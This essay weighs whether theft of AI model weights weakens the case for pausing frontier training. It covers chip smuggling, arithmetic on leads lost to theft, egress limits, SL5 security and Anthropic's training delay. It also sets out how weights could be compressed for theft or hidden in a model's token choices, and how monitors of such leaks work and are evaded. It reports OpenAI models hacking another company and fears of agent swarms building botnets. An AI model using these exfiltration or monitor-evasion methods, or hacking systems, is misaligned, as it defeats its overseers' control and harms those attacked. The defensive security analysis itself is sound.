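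Newer evidence also points to large-scale smuggling. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. On 4 December, in *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would power about a million of them. If many of the chips are newer models, their total computing power would be greater than that of a million H100s.

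China's own factories can't close the gap soon. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, has almost caught up with Nvidia in the Chinese market, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in total in 2026 and Nvidia 23 million. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. If it had to rely on Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

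Washington could increase China's computing power by selling it chips. CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, calculated that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

Chinese companies can also rent chips that they aren't allowed to buy. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted American chips in South-East Asia. This is legal because American export law covers sales of chips and not remote use. Renting is riskier with stolen weights, because the thief would have to load them onto someone else's machines.

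China has enough chips to make good use of a stolen model. By Epoch AI's median estimate, its smuggled chips alone equalled the whole stock of xAI, a leading American developer, at the end of 2025. China's government could also direct a large share of the national supply to one project. China's chip shortage mainly limits how many copies of a model it can run and how many experiments it can do.

A halt in training also doesn't stop chip factories. If the United States keeps its export controls and continues to install most of the world's new chips, the American companies will resume with a larger advantage in computing power than they had when they stopped. But they might buy fewer chips if investors expected a long pause.

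### Six months with and without a theft

An example with invented numbers helps separate the damage a theft does from the damage a pause does. The leader is nine months of progress ahead, where a month of progress is what the leader achieves in a month at its normal speed. The rival works at half that speed. A theft brings the rival level with the leader's best model on that day, and the rival then continues at half speed.

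The table gives the lead in months after six months have passed. A negative number means that the rival is in front.

| | Leader races | Leader pauses | Lead lost by pausing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | +12 | +6 | 6 |
| One theft, at month 2 | +2 | −2 | 4 |
| Persistent access from the start | 0 | −3 | 3 |

Without a theft, a leader that keeps racing makes six months of progress while the rival makes three, so the leader's advantage grows from nine months to 12. If the leader pauses, only the rival makes progress, and the advantage falls to six months.

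A theft at month 2 cuts the lead to zero. In the remaining four months, the rival makes two months of progress. A racing leader makes four and finishes two months ahead, while a paused leader makes none and finishes two months behind.

A rival with persistent access copies each new model as soon as it exists, so a leader that keeps racing never gets ahead. If the leader pauses, the rival can steal only the existing model, but it does so on the first day and makes three months of progress with it.

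Theft destroys the lead whether or not anyone pauses. One theft costs the racing leader ten months of lead and the paused leader eight.

The two months of pause before the theft don't reduce the leader's lead, because if the leader had kept working, the thief would have stolen that extra progress too. Only the four months after the theft reduce it. If the theft came at month 5, the pause would shorten the lead by one month.

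The same result holds for other numbers. If the rival works at a fraction *r* of the leader's speed and *d* months are left after the theft, a racing leader finishes (1 − *r*) × *d* months ahead, and a paused leader finishes *r* × *d* months behind. The two outcomes differ by *d* months, however fast the rival works. Neither outcome depends on the original nine-month lead, so a leader that had been two years ahead would end up in the same place.

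On these assumptions, theft doesn't make the leader lose more ground during a pause. The leader loses six months without a theft, four with one theft and three with persistent access. The skeptic's point is that theft wipes out the lead the leader started with. Without a theft, the leader could pause for 18 months before the rival drew level. After a theft, it has no lead left and each further month of pause puts the rival another half a month in front, so a six-month pause leaves the leader behind instead of comfortably ahead.

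How bad that would be depends on how much a lead of two or three months matters. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, complains that people talk about leading in AI without saying in what, by how much or for how long. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has AI in more of its factories, and the next release could reverse the order. Bauschard would take a lead seriously if it let one side attack the other's weapons and infrastructure in ways the other could not detect or counter. A rival two months ahead, with perhaps a seventh of the computing power, might not be able to do that. But if AI were rapidly improving itself, two months could mean a large difference in ability, and few governments would want to take that risk.

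### Changing the assumptions

The rival's speed is the least certain number in the illustration. The American lead stayed roughly steady from 2023 to early 2026, so Chinese companies must have progressed about as fast as American ones, though partly with American help. A stolen model that can do research would speed the rival up, but a shortage of chips would slow it down.

| Rival's speed after the theft | One theft, leader races | One theft, leader pauses | Persistent access, leader races | Persistent access, leader pauses |
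|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | +3 | −1 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Half | +2 | −2 | 0 | −3 |
| Three quarters | +1 | −3 | 0 | −4.5 |
| Full | 0 | −4 | 0 | −6 |

After one theft, the pause shortens the lead by four months in every row. With persistent access, it shortens the lead more when the rival works faster. If the rival works at the leader's full speed, the pause shortens the lead by six months, the same as with no theft.

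The zeros for a racing leader are favorable estimates, because a rival that can copy every new model could also add its own discoveries to it and might edge ahead even if the leader never paused.

A more serious weakness is that the illustration treats theft as equally likely in both cases. A skeptic could argue that a pause makes theft more likely, because the paused company's models stay valuable for longer and spies can spend months studying systems that hardly change.

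If a racing leader has a 30 percent chance of suffering the theft at month 2, its expected lead after six months is nine months. A paused leader with the same risk has an expected lead of 3.6 months, so pausing shortens the lead by 5.4 months. If pausing doubles the risk to 60 percent, the paused leader's expected lead is only 1.2 months, and pausing shortens the lead by 7.8 months, which is more than it would without any theft. If the company uses the pause to improve its security and halves the risk to 15 percent, pausing shortens the lead by only 4.2 months.

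This version of the theft argument does count against pausing, and it depends on whether the company uses the time to improve its security against theft, as Harjas and Parrack expect.

The illustration also assumes that the leader pauses for the full six months whatever happens. But a leader that discovered the theft at month 3 and resumed at once would be a month ahead again by month 6.

### If every model will leak

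The skeptic's claims about security can also support a pause. If a company can't keep any model secret, its rivals will also get whatever it trains, so it should not train a model that it wouldn't want them to have.

In the illustration, a rival with persistent access ends the six months 15 months beyond its starting point if the leader races, and 12 months beyond it if the leader pauses. Racing gains the leader no lead and moves the rival forward an extra three months.

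This matters most if the models are dangerous in themselves. After the July incident in which OpenAI's models hacked another company, Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents that is more capable but no better behaved could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A thief who copied such a model would get its bad behaviour along with its abilities.

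The skeptic replies that the rival will build dangerous models anyway. Bauschard quotes a version of this reply from Amodei, who thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because otherwise Chinese projects could overtake them. Those projects would then run the risks American companies are trying to prevent, and if nothing went wrong, China could dominate democracies militarily.

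Saying that the rival gets the dangerous model "anyway" ignores when it gets it. In the illustration, the model that a racing leader would have after six months is 15 months of work, at the leader's speed, beyond the rival's starting point. A rival working alone at half that speed would need 30 months to match it. If the leader races and the rival has persistent access, the rival gets that model in six months. If the leader pauses and the rival steals the existing model on the first day, the rival needs 12 months to reach the same level. So the pause delays the rival's dangerous model by six months even when security fails completely. If the rival can work at the leader's full speed, there is no delay, because it reaches that level in six months either way.

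The skeptic's reply is therefore stronger when the rival's own research is strong, but such a rival also has less need to steal. China could probably build such models without American help, but later, because it is short of chips. In that case, a pause would delay the danger without removing it.

The skeptic can still object that the leader would spend that time in a weaker position. If the leader races and the rival copies everything, both end up with equally powerful models. If the leader pauses, the models are less powerful, but the rival has the better one. People who mainly fear what the models might do by themselves will prefer the pause, while those who mainly fear the rival will prefer to race, and more evidence about security won't settle that disagreement.

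Lifland belongs to the first group but takes the rival seriously. His group's overall goal is to prevent anyone from building AI that threatens humanity's survival until developers know with high confidence how to make it safe. If negotiations failed and the United States had to resume development, he would want it to try to slow China down at the same time. The skeptic's reply takes China's speed as given, while Lifland treats it as something American policy can affect. If China agreed to pause, it would not be racing at all.

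### Would better security make the race worse?

Theft could also change how governments behave, and writers on online forums have argued about whether it would make a race more or less likely.

One argument holds that an early theft would push the American government into racing. A company with weak security builds a model that makes AI research ten times faster, and China steals it immediately. Washington then secures the company's later models against theft, but China's research is now much faster too. To stay ahead, the United States races towards AI far more intelligent than people. If strong security had been ready earlier, the country would have had a longer lead and a better negotiating position.

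Uncertainty adds to the pressure. In a version with numbers, the leader has a model that can do 90 percent of AI research and enough chips to reach superintelligence in two steps of about four months each. The rival has stolen the model but has only a fifth of the chips, so each step would take it about 20 months. The leader should have plenty of time, but neither side knows these figures, and the leader can't rule out that the rival will reach superintelligence in five months. If the rival had been forced to build its own version of the model, it would have needed at least another 12 months, and the leader could have counted on 17 months for safety research and negotiations.

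The problem in this story is timing, because the theft happens just before the security is in place. Companies could avoid this by stopping to improve their defences before they train a model that can do most AI research. The participant who told the story doubted that companies would do so unprompted, and worried that a pause at that stage might come too early. The participant thought it would be more useful to save the pause for when truly transformative AI exists and researchers can study it.

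The opposing argument is that strong security could encourage a race. If the loser can steal the winner's model, the winner's advantage won't last long, and coming second isn't a disaster. Securing the weights lets the winner keep its advantage, which gives both sides more reason to try to win. The writer who suggested this didn't claim that the effect was likely or that companies should leave their weights unprotected.

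Another participant argued that stealing can be reassuring. A government that can't see its rival's models may fear that it has fallen far behind and speed up. If it has copies of them, it can see how its own compare, just as nuclear powers are calmer when they can count each other's missiles. Critics of the comparison pointed out that a government can use a stolen model to build better ones, but gains no missiles by counting its rival's.

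The six-month illustration gives some support to the idea that security encourages racing. A leader that races instead of pausing gains six extra months of lead if nobody steals anything, but only three if its rival has persistent access. However, the secure leader stays ahead even if it pauses, while the leader with the leak has to race just to stay level. A government that wants the largest possible lead will therefore be more tempted to race when its weights are secure, while one that mainly fears falling behind will be more tempted when they are not. Amodei and most others who cite China against a pause talk about falling behind, so in the American case theft seems more likely than security to start a race.

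Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, a research group, which warned that if China's government believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or sabotage American AI projects before the advantage became permanent. Securing model weights would make that advantage last longer, which would give the Chinese government more reason to act early. It would have less reason if it could see that the companies had stopped training more powerful models.

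## Reply one: a pause needs protection only while it lasts

A company that pauses needs to protect its models for only about as long as the pause lasts, which might be six weeks or six months. Once it resumes training, newer models replace the old ones, and the old weights lose much of their value to a thief. Even postponing a theft helps, because a paused leader falls behind only in the months after the theft.

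Supporters of a pause can make this reply even if they accept that a determined state will eventually get into any company, because the reply depends on how long that takes.

### From two years to six weeks

We can see how much the length of a pause matters from the standard that the security veteran dismissed as unreachable, an 80 to 90 percent chance of keeping the weights from a top-priority Chinese operation for two years. Suppose a company met that standard and the risk were the same every month. If the monthly risk is *m*, the chance of getting through 24 months without a theft is (1 − *m*)²⁴. That chance is 80 percent when *m* is about 0.9 percent, and 90 percent when *m* is about 0.4 percent.

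The table applies those rates to shorter periods and adds two companies with much worse security.

| Chance of a theft | Monthly risk | No theft in six weeks | No theft in six months | No theft in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% over two years | 0.4% | 99% | 97% | 90% |
| 20% over two years | 0.9% | 99% | 95% | 80% |
| 50% in one year | 5.6% | 92% | 71% | 25% |
| 90% in one year | 17.5% | 77% | 32% | 1% |

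A company with a 50 percent chance of a theft within a year has a 92 percent chance of getting through a six-week pause without one. Over six months that chance falls to 71 percent, which many people would find too low for something this important. Nobody knows the real rate of theft for any AI company. But the leading ones are at about SL3, where a top-priority state operation should usually succeed, so the lower two rows probably describe them better than the upper two.

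### Why the risk may not be constant

The arithmetic assumes that risk builds up steadily, so that halving the length of a pause roughly halves a small risk. But suppose the 50 percent figure expresses doubt about whether Chinese intelligence already has a way into the company's network. If it does, it copies the weights on the first day of the pause, and if it doesn't, it never gets in. The chance of theft is then 50 percent for a pause of any length, so shortening the pause doesn't reduce the risk.

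The state also chooses when to act. A spy who can steal a model only once, because the theft will expose her, would rather wait for a better model. When a company announces it has stopped training, she learns that no better model is coming for a while. If it also announces it is tightening security, she has a reason to act before the new protections are in place. The first weeks of a pause could therefore be the most dangerous.

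Another consideration makes the constant rate look too pessimistic. RAND describes top-priority operations as taking years, so a state that started from nothing when the pause was announced might not be ready before a short pause ended. This is only mildly reassuring, since the leading AI companies have been obvious targets for some time.

The rate can also change during the pause, rising if the rival's hackers get better AI tools and falling if the company improves its defences. If the company with a 50 percent yearly risk improved its defences enough after three months to meet the lower end of the two-year standard, its chance of getting through six months would rise from 71 to 82 percent. Most of the remaining risk would come from the three months before the improvement.

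### Making a large file slow to move

The most direct way to delay a theft is an egress limit, a cap on the rate at which data can leave the system that holds the weights. Brundage's case for guarding weights rests largely on their size. Writing out a trillion parameters by hand, at one per second, would take about 32,000 years. Computers are faster, but a company can restrict the speed of its network connections.

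The limit on outgoing data works even if the company doesn't know which password the thief has or which flaw she used. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes of anything over its network. The company still has to make sure that the thief can't switch off the limit, which is why RAND's SL4 calls for hardware to enforce it.

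Under a limit of one gigabyte a day, a two-terabyte file takes 2,000 days to move out, or about five and a half years. But a thief can compress the file first, and the company may need a looser limit. At 10 gigabytes a day, a copy compressed to 500 gigabytes would take only 50 days.

| Size of the copy | At 1 GB a day | At 10 GB a day | At 1 TB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TB, uncompressed | 2,000 days | 200 days | 2 days |
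| 500 GB, compressed 4 times | 500 days | 50 days | 12 hours |
| 125 GB, compressed 16 times | 125 days | 12.5 days | 3 hours |
| 20 GB, compressed 100 times | 20 days | 2 days | 29 minutes |

The last two rows use figures from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). Developers usually compress a model no more than about fourfold, because they want it to run quickly afterwards. A thief can accept a file that won't run until she has spent time and computing power repairing it. Brown and colleagues divided a model's weights into small groups and replaced each group with the closest match from a short list of standard patterns. They then compressed the remaining errors the same way. To restore the model, they rebuilt the weights from the patterns and trained it a little more.

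This compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters 16-fold and reduced its accuracy on a standard knowledge test by 1.6 percent. The repair took a billion tokens of training, about 0.01 percent of what the original developer had used. A model with random weights did no better than guessing after the same training, so the compressed file must have preserved the knowledge.

The evidence for much higher compression is weaker. Brown and colleagues suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink 160-fold, but they base this on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, not on how well a restored model worked. They also found that larger models seemed easier to compress. If that pattern holds, leading models, which are far larger than this one, would be harder to protect. A company planning a six-month pause would be unwise to rely on an egress limit that protects only the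 uncompressed file.

The defender would also want to notice the theft while it was happening. Brown and colleagues assume that the defender has the same chance of spotting the thief each day. If that chance is 1 percent, a thief who needs 200 days has a 13 percent chance of finishing unnoticed, while one who needs 12.5 days has an 88 percent chance. Compression therefore helps a thief by both shortening the job and leaving less time for anyone to discover it.

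Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced preliminary egress controls, along with more than 100 other security measures. The controls can block suspicious traffic when unusually large amounts of data are leaving its network. The company hoped eventually to set limits so low that a thief would find it very difficult to finish the theft before being caught, even after breaking into much of the network. It also found that imposing limits forced it to work out where its data was going, which helped it detect and respond to attacks. Anthropic didn't publish the limits, so outsiders can't calculate how many days they would delay a theft.

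### A model on sale and a model held back

A company can't set its egress limit below the amount of data its customers need. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user of a text service receives 10 pages a day, or about 30 kilobytes. A hundred million such users would receive about three terabytes a day, more than the uncompressed file in the table. Pictures, speech and video would add far more.

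The thief may not be able to use all of that capacity. If the company inspects outgoing traffic and lets through only genuine-looking answers, she has to hide pieces of the file inside answers to accounts she controls. Suppose she has 20,000 accounts, about as many as in the distillation network that Anthropic described, and can use a tenth of each answer for hidden data. At 10 pages per account a day, she gets out 60 megabytes a day, and a 125-gigabyte copy takes nearly six years. At 1,000 pages per account a day, it takes only three weeks, so the protection depends on catching accounts that ask for too much.

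*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends several further checks, including verifying customers' identities and letting messages leave the network only in reply to incoming requests. A thief inside the network then can't send data out unless someone outside requests each piece.

A model that the company uses only internally is much easier to protect. If 1,000 researchers each read 100 pages of its answers a day, the total is about 300 megabytes, well under a one-gigabyte limit. AI agents that run experiments around the clock produce far more data, but the company can keep most of it next to the weights and let out only the results.

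*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes a compromise for models that the company wants to use more widely. A weaker model writes the full answers and asks the stronger one questions whose answers take up very few bits. The weaker model can send out as much text as customers want, while almost nothing leaves the machines that hold the stronger one. More generally, text compresses very well and weights usually less well, so a company can compress its legitimate traffic and set a tighter limit on outgoing data.

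RAND reported a "heated debate" among its security experts about limiting output from systems with access to the weights. Some considered it an incredibly useful tool that need not get in the way of legitimate work, while others thought it was ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use. They may disagree partly because they were picturing different systems, since the second group's worry fits a public service much better than a model that a few hundred people use. A pause doesn't settle the debate, but it lets a company hold back more of its models.

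Egress limits also don't stop someone from carrying out a hard drive. Brown and colleagues exclude that case by assuming the attacker has no one inside the building. A company would need searches, guards and multi-person rules to make their calculation apply to a state that recruits employees.

### Encrypting the weights while the model runs

Companies can already encrypt weights in storage and on the way between data centres. But ordinary chips need the weights unencrypted to calculate with them, so an attacker who controls the server can read them from memory. Confidential computing aims to prevent this by decrypting the weights only inside a protected part of the hardware, which even the server's administrator can't look into. Before it receives the key, the hardware sends a signed statement of what software it is running, so the key's owner can refuse a machine that someone has tampered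 with.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, though they disagreed about much else. In mid-2024 RAND thought it was feasible in the near term but not ready for commercial use. Brundage later wrote that the available features didn't scale to the largest models and that nobody had tested them enough to know whether they would withstand serious attackers.

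According to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the hardware has since improved, but not enough for SL5. Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips still depend on the server's main processor to keep their memory private and check their code, so an attacker who controls that processor may be able to defeat the protection. Chip makers also generally don't promise that their chips will resist physical attack. And current systems can't stop an attacker from leaking data through a sequence of permitted operations that are each harmless on their own.

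Thiergart and colleagues see two promising solutions. With a research design called Ascend-CC, the owner no longer has to trust the main processor. A company could also let its chips run only larger, ready-made blocks of operations that it has checked for leaks. This second approach wouldn't need the chip maker's cooperation, but it might be complicated to build. New security features in chips take years to develop, so a company that pauses now has to use chips it can already buy.

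### What a company can do once training stops

A paused company can take some of its weights offline without waiting for better chips. Even if it keeps selling its best model, it can move unreleased models, older versions and backups onto the isolated machines that RAND recommends for SL5. The rules there should prevent even authorised people from taking large amounts of data out of the room.

Finding every copy of the weights takes work. RAND warns that a thief can get around otherwise thorough security by finding a less secure copy, and it accepts that a company at SL2 may have copies it isn't tracking, for example because a researcher put one on a separate server. Engineers can clean up these stray copies more easily when nobody is setting up a new training run, and they can cut the number of people with access at the same time.

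Taking a model offline makes the pause less useful. If the company encrypts its newest model and locks it in a vault, the weights are about as safe as they can be, but nobody can use the model to learn how to control more powerful ones. Researchers could instead work on isolated machines in the same building, though this would be slower and less convenient. The company has to decide which models its safety work needs.

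People who think state-proof security is unachievable sometimes argue that building it would stop a company's training for months or even years. If they are right, a company that pauses briefly may not finish building it before training resumes.

### The SL5 Standard and its timetable

The most detailed plan for that work comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that began in March 2025 and brings together engineers, AI companies' security staff and government specialists. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the first draft of its standard, which appeared in March 2026. The draft's acknowledgments include senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, who don't necessarily endorse all of it. The web edition of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), updated in June, has 43 controls in 10 families.

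Under the controls, the network has no outside connections. Inside it, the company keeps the weights in separate "weight enclaves", each in a single building, where chips run only code that the company has tested and signed. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave. Anyone who needs to move more than that has to carry it on an encrypted drive. The building has shielding against stray signals, and staff can't bring in phones, cameras or anything with a microphone or a wireless connection.

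This design suits a model that its developer holds back. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company that is close to automating AI research and gets more value from using a model internally than from selling it. The public can't reach anything on their network. A company that stopped training but kept selling models would therefore have to leave its best model outside the protected network or sell only weaker ones.

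In one respect, the standard is easier to follow during a pause, because a company that isn't training has no training run to split between sites. Developers may want to spread a large run across several sites, and Thiergart and colleagues admit that this might be infeasible if the sites have to exchange large amounts of data on physical drives.

The timetable is less encouraging. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Its description of the project, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, gives three to six months for switching it on and predicts that, on the current path, companies will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. The draft concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff because these "cannot be retrofitted on short notice" and companies need to start on them years ahead.

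Thiergart and colleagues leave several questions open, including how low the limit on outgoing data should be, whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help, and whether suitable chips will be available in time. According to RAND, SL5 was out of reach in 2024, and the 2026 draft is a plan to reach it over several years.

Most of the pauses under discussion are much shorter. Anthropic's delay is at least six weeks, Amodei's proposed waiting period is 60 to 90 days, and the 2023 open letter asked for six months. Even if a company had finished all the preparation, switching on SL5 could take all of a six-month pause. A company that hadn't would resume training with the buildings unfinished. To avoid this, a company could build SL5 beforehand and use the pause to switch it on.

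Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that if American national security suddenly depended on protecting AI systems from rival states, the country would be years away from being able to do it. As a first step, he wants the government to fund small, highly secure data centres that can run models but not carry out their main training. These could protect a model in an emergency, when its developer discovers only after training it that it is dangerous or strategically important. A paused company mostly needs to run and study existing models, so a small centre could be enough for a pause long before anyone builds full-sized SL5 data centres, which Nevo expects to cost tens of billions of dollars.

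### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic is trying a small version of this. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had postponed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, from November to January. His main reasons were to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. He wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

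Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to alignment, security and related projects.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) reports that the delay covers pretraining, not all of Anthropic's research and development. Customers can still use the company's existing models. Separately, Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the filters that catch misuse, and it limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. Johnson (2026) quotes Amodei on both decisions in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

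Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. But when the AI Futures Project modelled the effect, Lifland reports, the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period would have a larger effect if the company kept it up as AI research speeds up. The group estimates that it would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

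A six-week delay can have such a small effect because research continues. Anthropic's researchers can keep finding better methods while they wait and use them in January, so the next model will start late but may be better than it would have been in November. ABC News reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also found that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

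Some readers doubted that the delay was a pause. In a comment on the post by StanislavKrym, one asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining another model and be using the time for its later training stages, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that faking such a public statement would be risky because an employee would probably expose it.

For security, the estimate of two to three days matters less than the work the company does during the delay. The next model's weights don't exist yet, so nobody can steal them in December, and any improvement to the defences will still be in place when training starts. The delay protects Anthropic's existing models less, because their weights must stay on machines that serve customers. Six weeks is enough time to tighten an egress limit or withdraw people's access, but not to design a chip or put up a shielded building.

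### Pauses long enough to matter

The skeptic can accept nearly all of this and still object that it works only for pauses too short to be useful. If a six-week delay in training postpones dangerous AI by a few days, it hardly matters that a company can keep its weights safe for six weeks. Lifland's group thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. A company that met the two-year standard throughout would have a 57 to 77 percent chance of avoiding theft for five years, and a 33 to 59 percent chance for ten. A company with a 50 percent yearly risk would have only a 3 percent chance of avoiding theft for five years.

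Some people think a shorter pause could be useful. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of study could make a great difference, and the two-year standard would cover that time if a company could meet it. How much a pause achieves also depends on what the company stops. A six-month pause on both research and training would delay dangerous AI more than a six-month pause on training alone.

If the rival keeps developing its own models during a long pause, the weights also need protection only until it catches up, because stealing them after that gains it little. But in a verified international halt, the rival isn't supposed to be training better models, so the best existing ones stay worth stealing for as long as the halt lasts. The skeptic's rejoinder is therefore strongest against the kind of pause that Lifland's group considers necessary.

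A long pause would leave time to build better defences, but the years before they were ready would still be dangerous. Suppose a company faced a 50 percent yearly risk of theft for two years while it built SL5, then met the lower end of the two-year standard for three more. Its chance of getting through all five years without a theft would be about 18 percent, compared with 57 percent if it had met that standard from the start. A company that expects to need a long pause should therefore build its defences before the pause begins. The skeptic will point out that if this takes until 2028 or 2029, AI development will have continued in the meantime.

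## Reply two: theft can be detected in time to respond

The company or government behind a pause could make it conditional instead of committing to a fixed end date. The pause would continue as long as nobody found evidence of a theft. If someone did, the company would resume training or the government would retaliate. Supporters of a pause can then admit that the weights might leak, but they have to show that someone would notice quickly, because a paused leader loses ground every month between the theft and the day it resumes training.

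A defender might notice the thief breaking in, copying the weights or using the copy afterwards.

| What the defender discovers | What the thief has by then | What a response can still achieve |
|---|---|---|
| The intrusion | Access to the network, perhaps without any weights | Prevent the theft |
| The copying | Part of the file, or all of it | Stop the transfer, if there is time |
| Use of the stolen model | A working model | End the pause or punish the thief |

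If the company throws out an intruder before she has copied anything important, the pause can go on. Once she has a complete copy, nobody can take it back, and discovering the theft quickly only limits how long the leader stays paused while the rival works.

### Spotting the intruder

An access log records which account opened which file, and when. Google had such records of Linwei Ding's uploads, but nobody looked at them until 19 months after the first upload. Software can check the logs instead and raise an alarm when an account reads far more data than usual. Such alarms work better during a pause, because few people then have a reason to move weights, so a transfer stands out.

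Decoys give a clearer signal. The company might create a folder that seems to hold the weights of an unreleased model, tell almost nobody about it, and raise an alarm whenever someone opens it. No employee needs that folder for work, so whoever opens it is either a thief or looking where they shouldn't.

NVIDIA describes a decoy model file that can alert its owner after a thief has taken it. Pickle, a common format for model files, allows a file to include code that runs when someone loads it, and the owner can add code that contacts a server the owner monitors. A careful thief would load the file on a machine with no internet connection, so the absence of an alert is weak evidence that no one has stolen the file.

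The time between an intrusion and its discovery is called the dwell time. Some of the best recent figures come from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, which spent more than 500,000 hours investigating break-ins in 2025. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) puts the median dwell time at 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Many of those break-ins were by criminals, who want quick results and often reveal themselves by demanding a ransom. For cyber espionage the median was 122 days, and spies who used a malicious program called BRICKSTORM went unnoticed for nearly 400 days. Only 52 percent of victims found the first evidence themselves.

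BRICKSTORM runs on network equipment that usually can't run monitoring software, and it often survives attempts to remove it. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days, so by the time they find the program, they can't tell how the spies got in or how far they went. In a conditional pause, such a company would know that spies had been in its network for a year but not whether they had taken the weights. Kutscher recommends keeping logs much longer, which is a cheap improvement.

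RAND is more pessimistic, saying that most intrusions by "advanced persistent threats" (skilled, patient attackers such as state hackers) last for years before anyone discovers them. Both accounts could be right, because Mandiant can only time the intrusions that somebody found, and its median leaves out spies who are still inside. A leading AI company probably watches its network more closely than the average victim, but it also attracts better spies. I'd treat 122 days as an optimistic figure for a top-priority operation.

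### Checking the answers that leave

A thief who controls a server that runs the model can smuggle the weights out inside the model's answers. When several next tokens would all sound natural, she can encode part of the weights in which one she picks. An accomplice posing as a customer can then decode the replies, which would look ordinary to anyone else.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes a way to catch this. A model normally uses random numbers to choose among likely tokens, and the computer generates those numbers from a starting value called a seed. If the company records the question, the answer and the seed, it can rerun the model on a separate, well-guarded server and should get the same tokens. The thief's substitutions show up as mismatches. The company needs to check only a random sample of answers, and checking an answer takes less computing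 time than generating it, because the model can process all the tokens of a finished text at once.

Honest servers also produce mismatches, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how busy they are. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one is chosen. In the experiments, more than one token was plausible at only about 2 percent of positions, so a thief would have few places to hide data. On a model with 30 billion parameters, the checks cut the information she could hide to less than 0.5 percent of what the traffic could otherwise carry. At 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

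The company still has to decide when the mismatches justify an alarm. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) first tried raising an alarm as soon as the earlier method classed a token as dangerous. This alarm went off for nearly every honest server and missed an attacker who didn't know the seed.

Their own monitor combines weak evidence from many answers, much as a gambler's winnings build up over many bets. In a simplified version with invented numbers, 10 percent of an honest server's answers contain a suspicious mismatch. The monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 2.8 after each suspicious answer and by 0.8 after each other answer. For an honest server, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the bet is fair. If a thief's tampering makes half of the answers suspicious, the score typically grows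 by about 50 percent per answer and passes 200 after about 14 answers.

A gambler who starts a fair game with one dollar and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200 dollars. An alarm set at 200 therefore has at most a 0.5 percent chance of ever going off for an honest server. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5 percent for errors in measuring how often honest servers look suspicious, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 1 percent however long the monitoring lasts.

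The tests covered four open models with up to 32 billion parameters, using 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers for each attack. The monitor always caught an attacker who didn't know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, and never raised a false alarm. An attacker who knew the seed could make changes only where honest servers also make mistakes. On two of the four models, the monitor missed almost all of this attacker's leaks.

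Those leaks were slow, at a few hundredths of a bit per token. At that rate, a thief with 20,000 busy accounts would need about six years, instead of three weeks, to smuggle out a compressed copy. A password or an encryption key is small enough to smuggle out at either rate.

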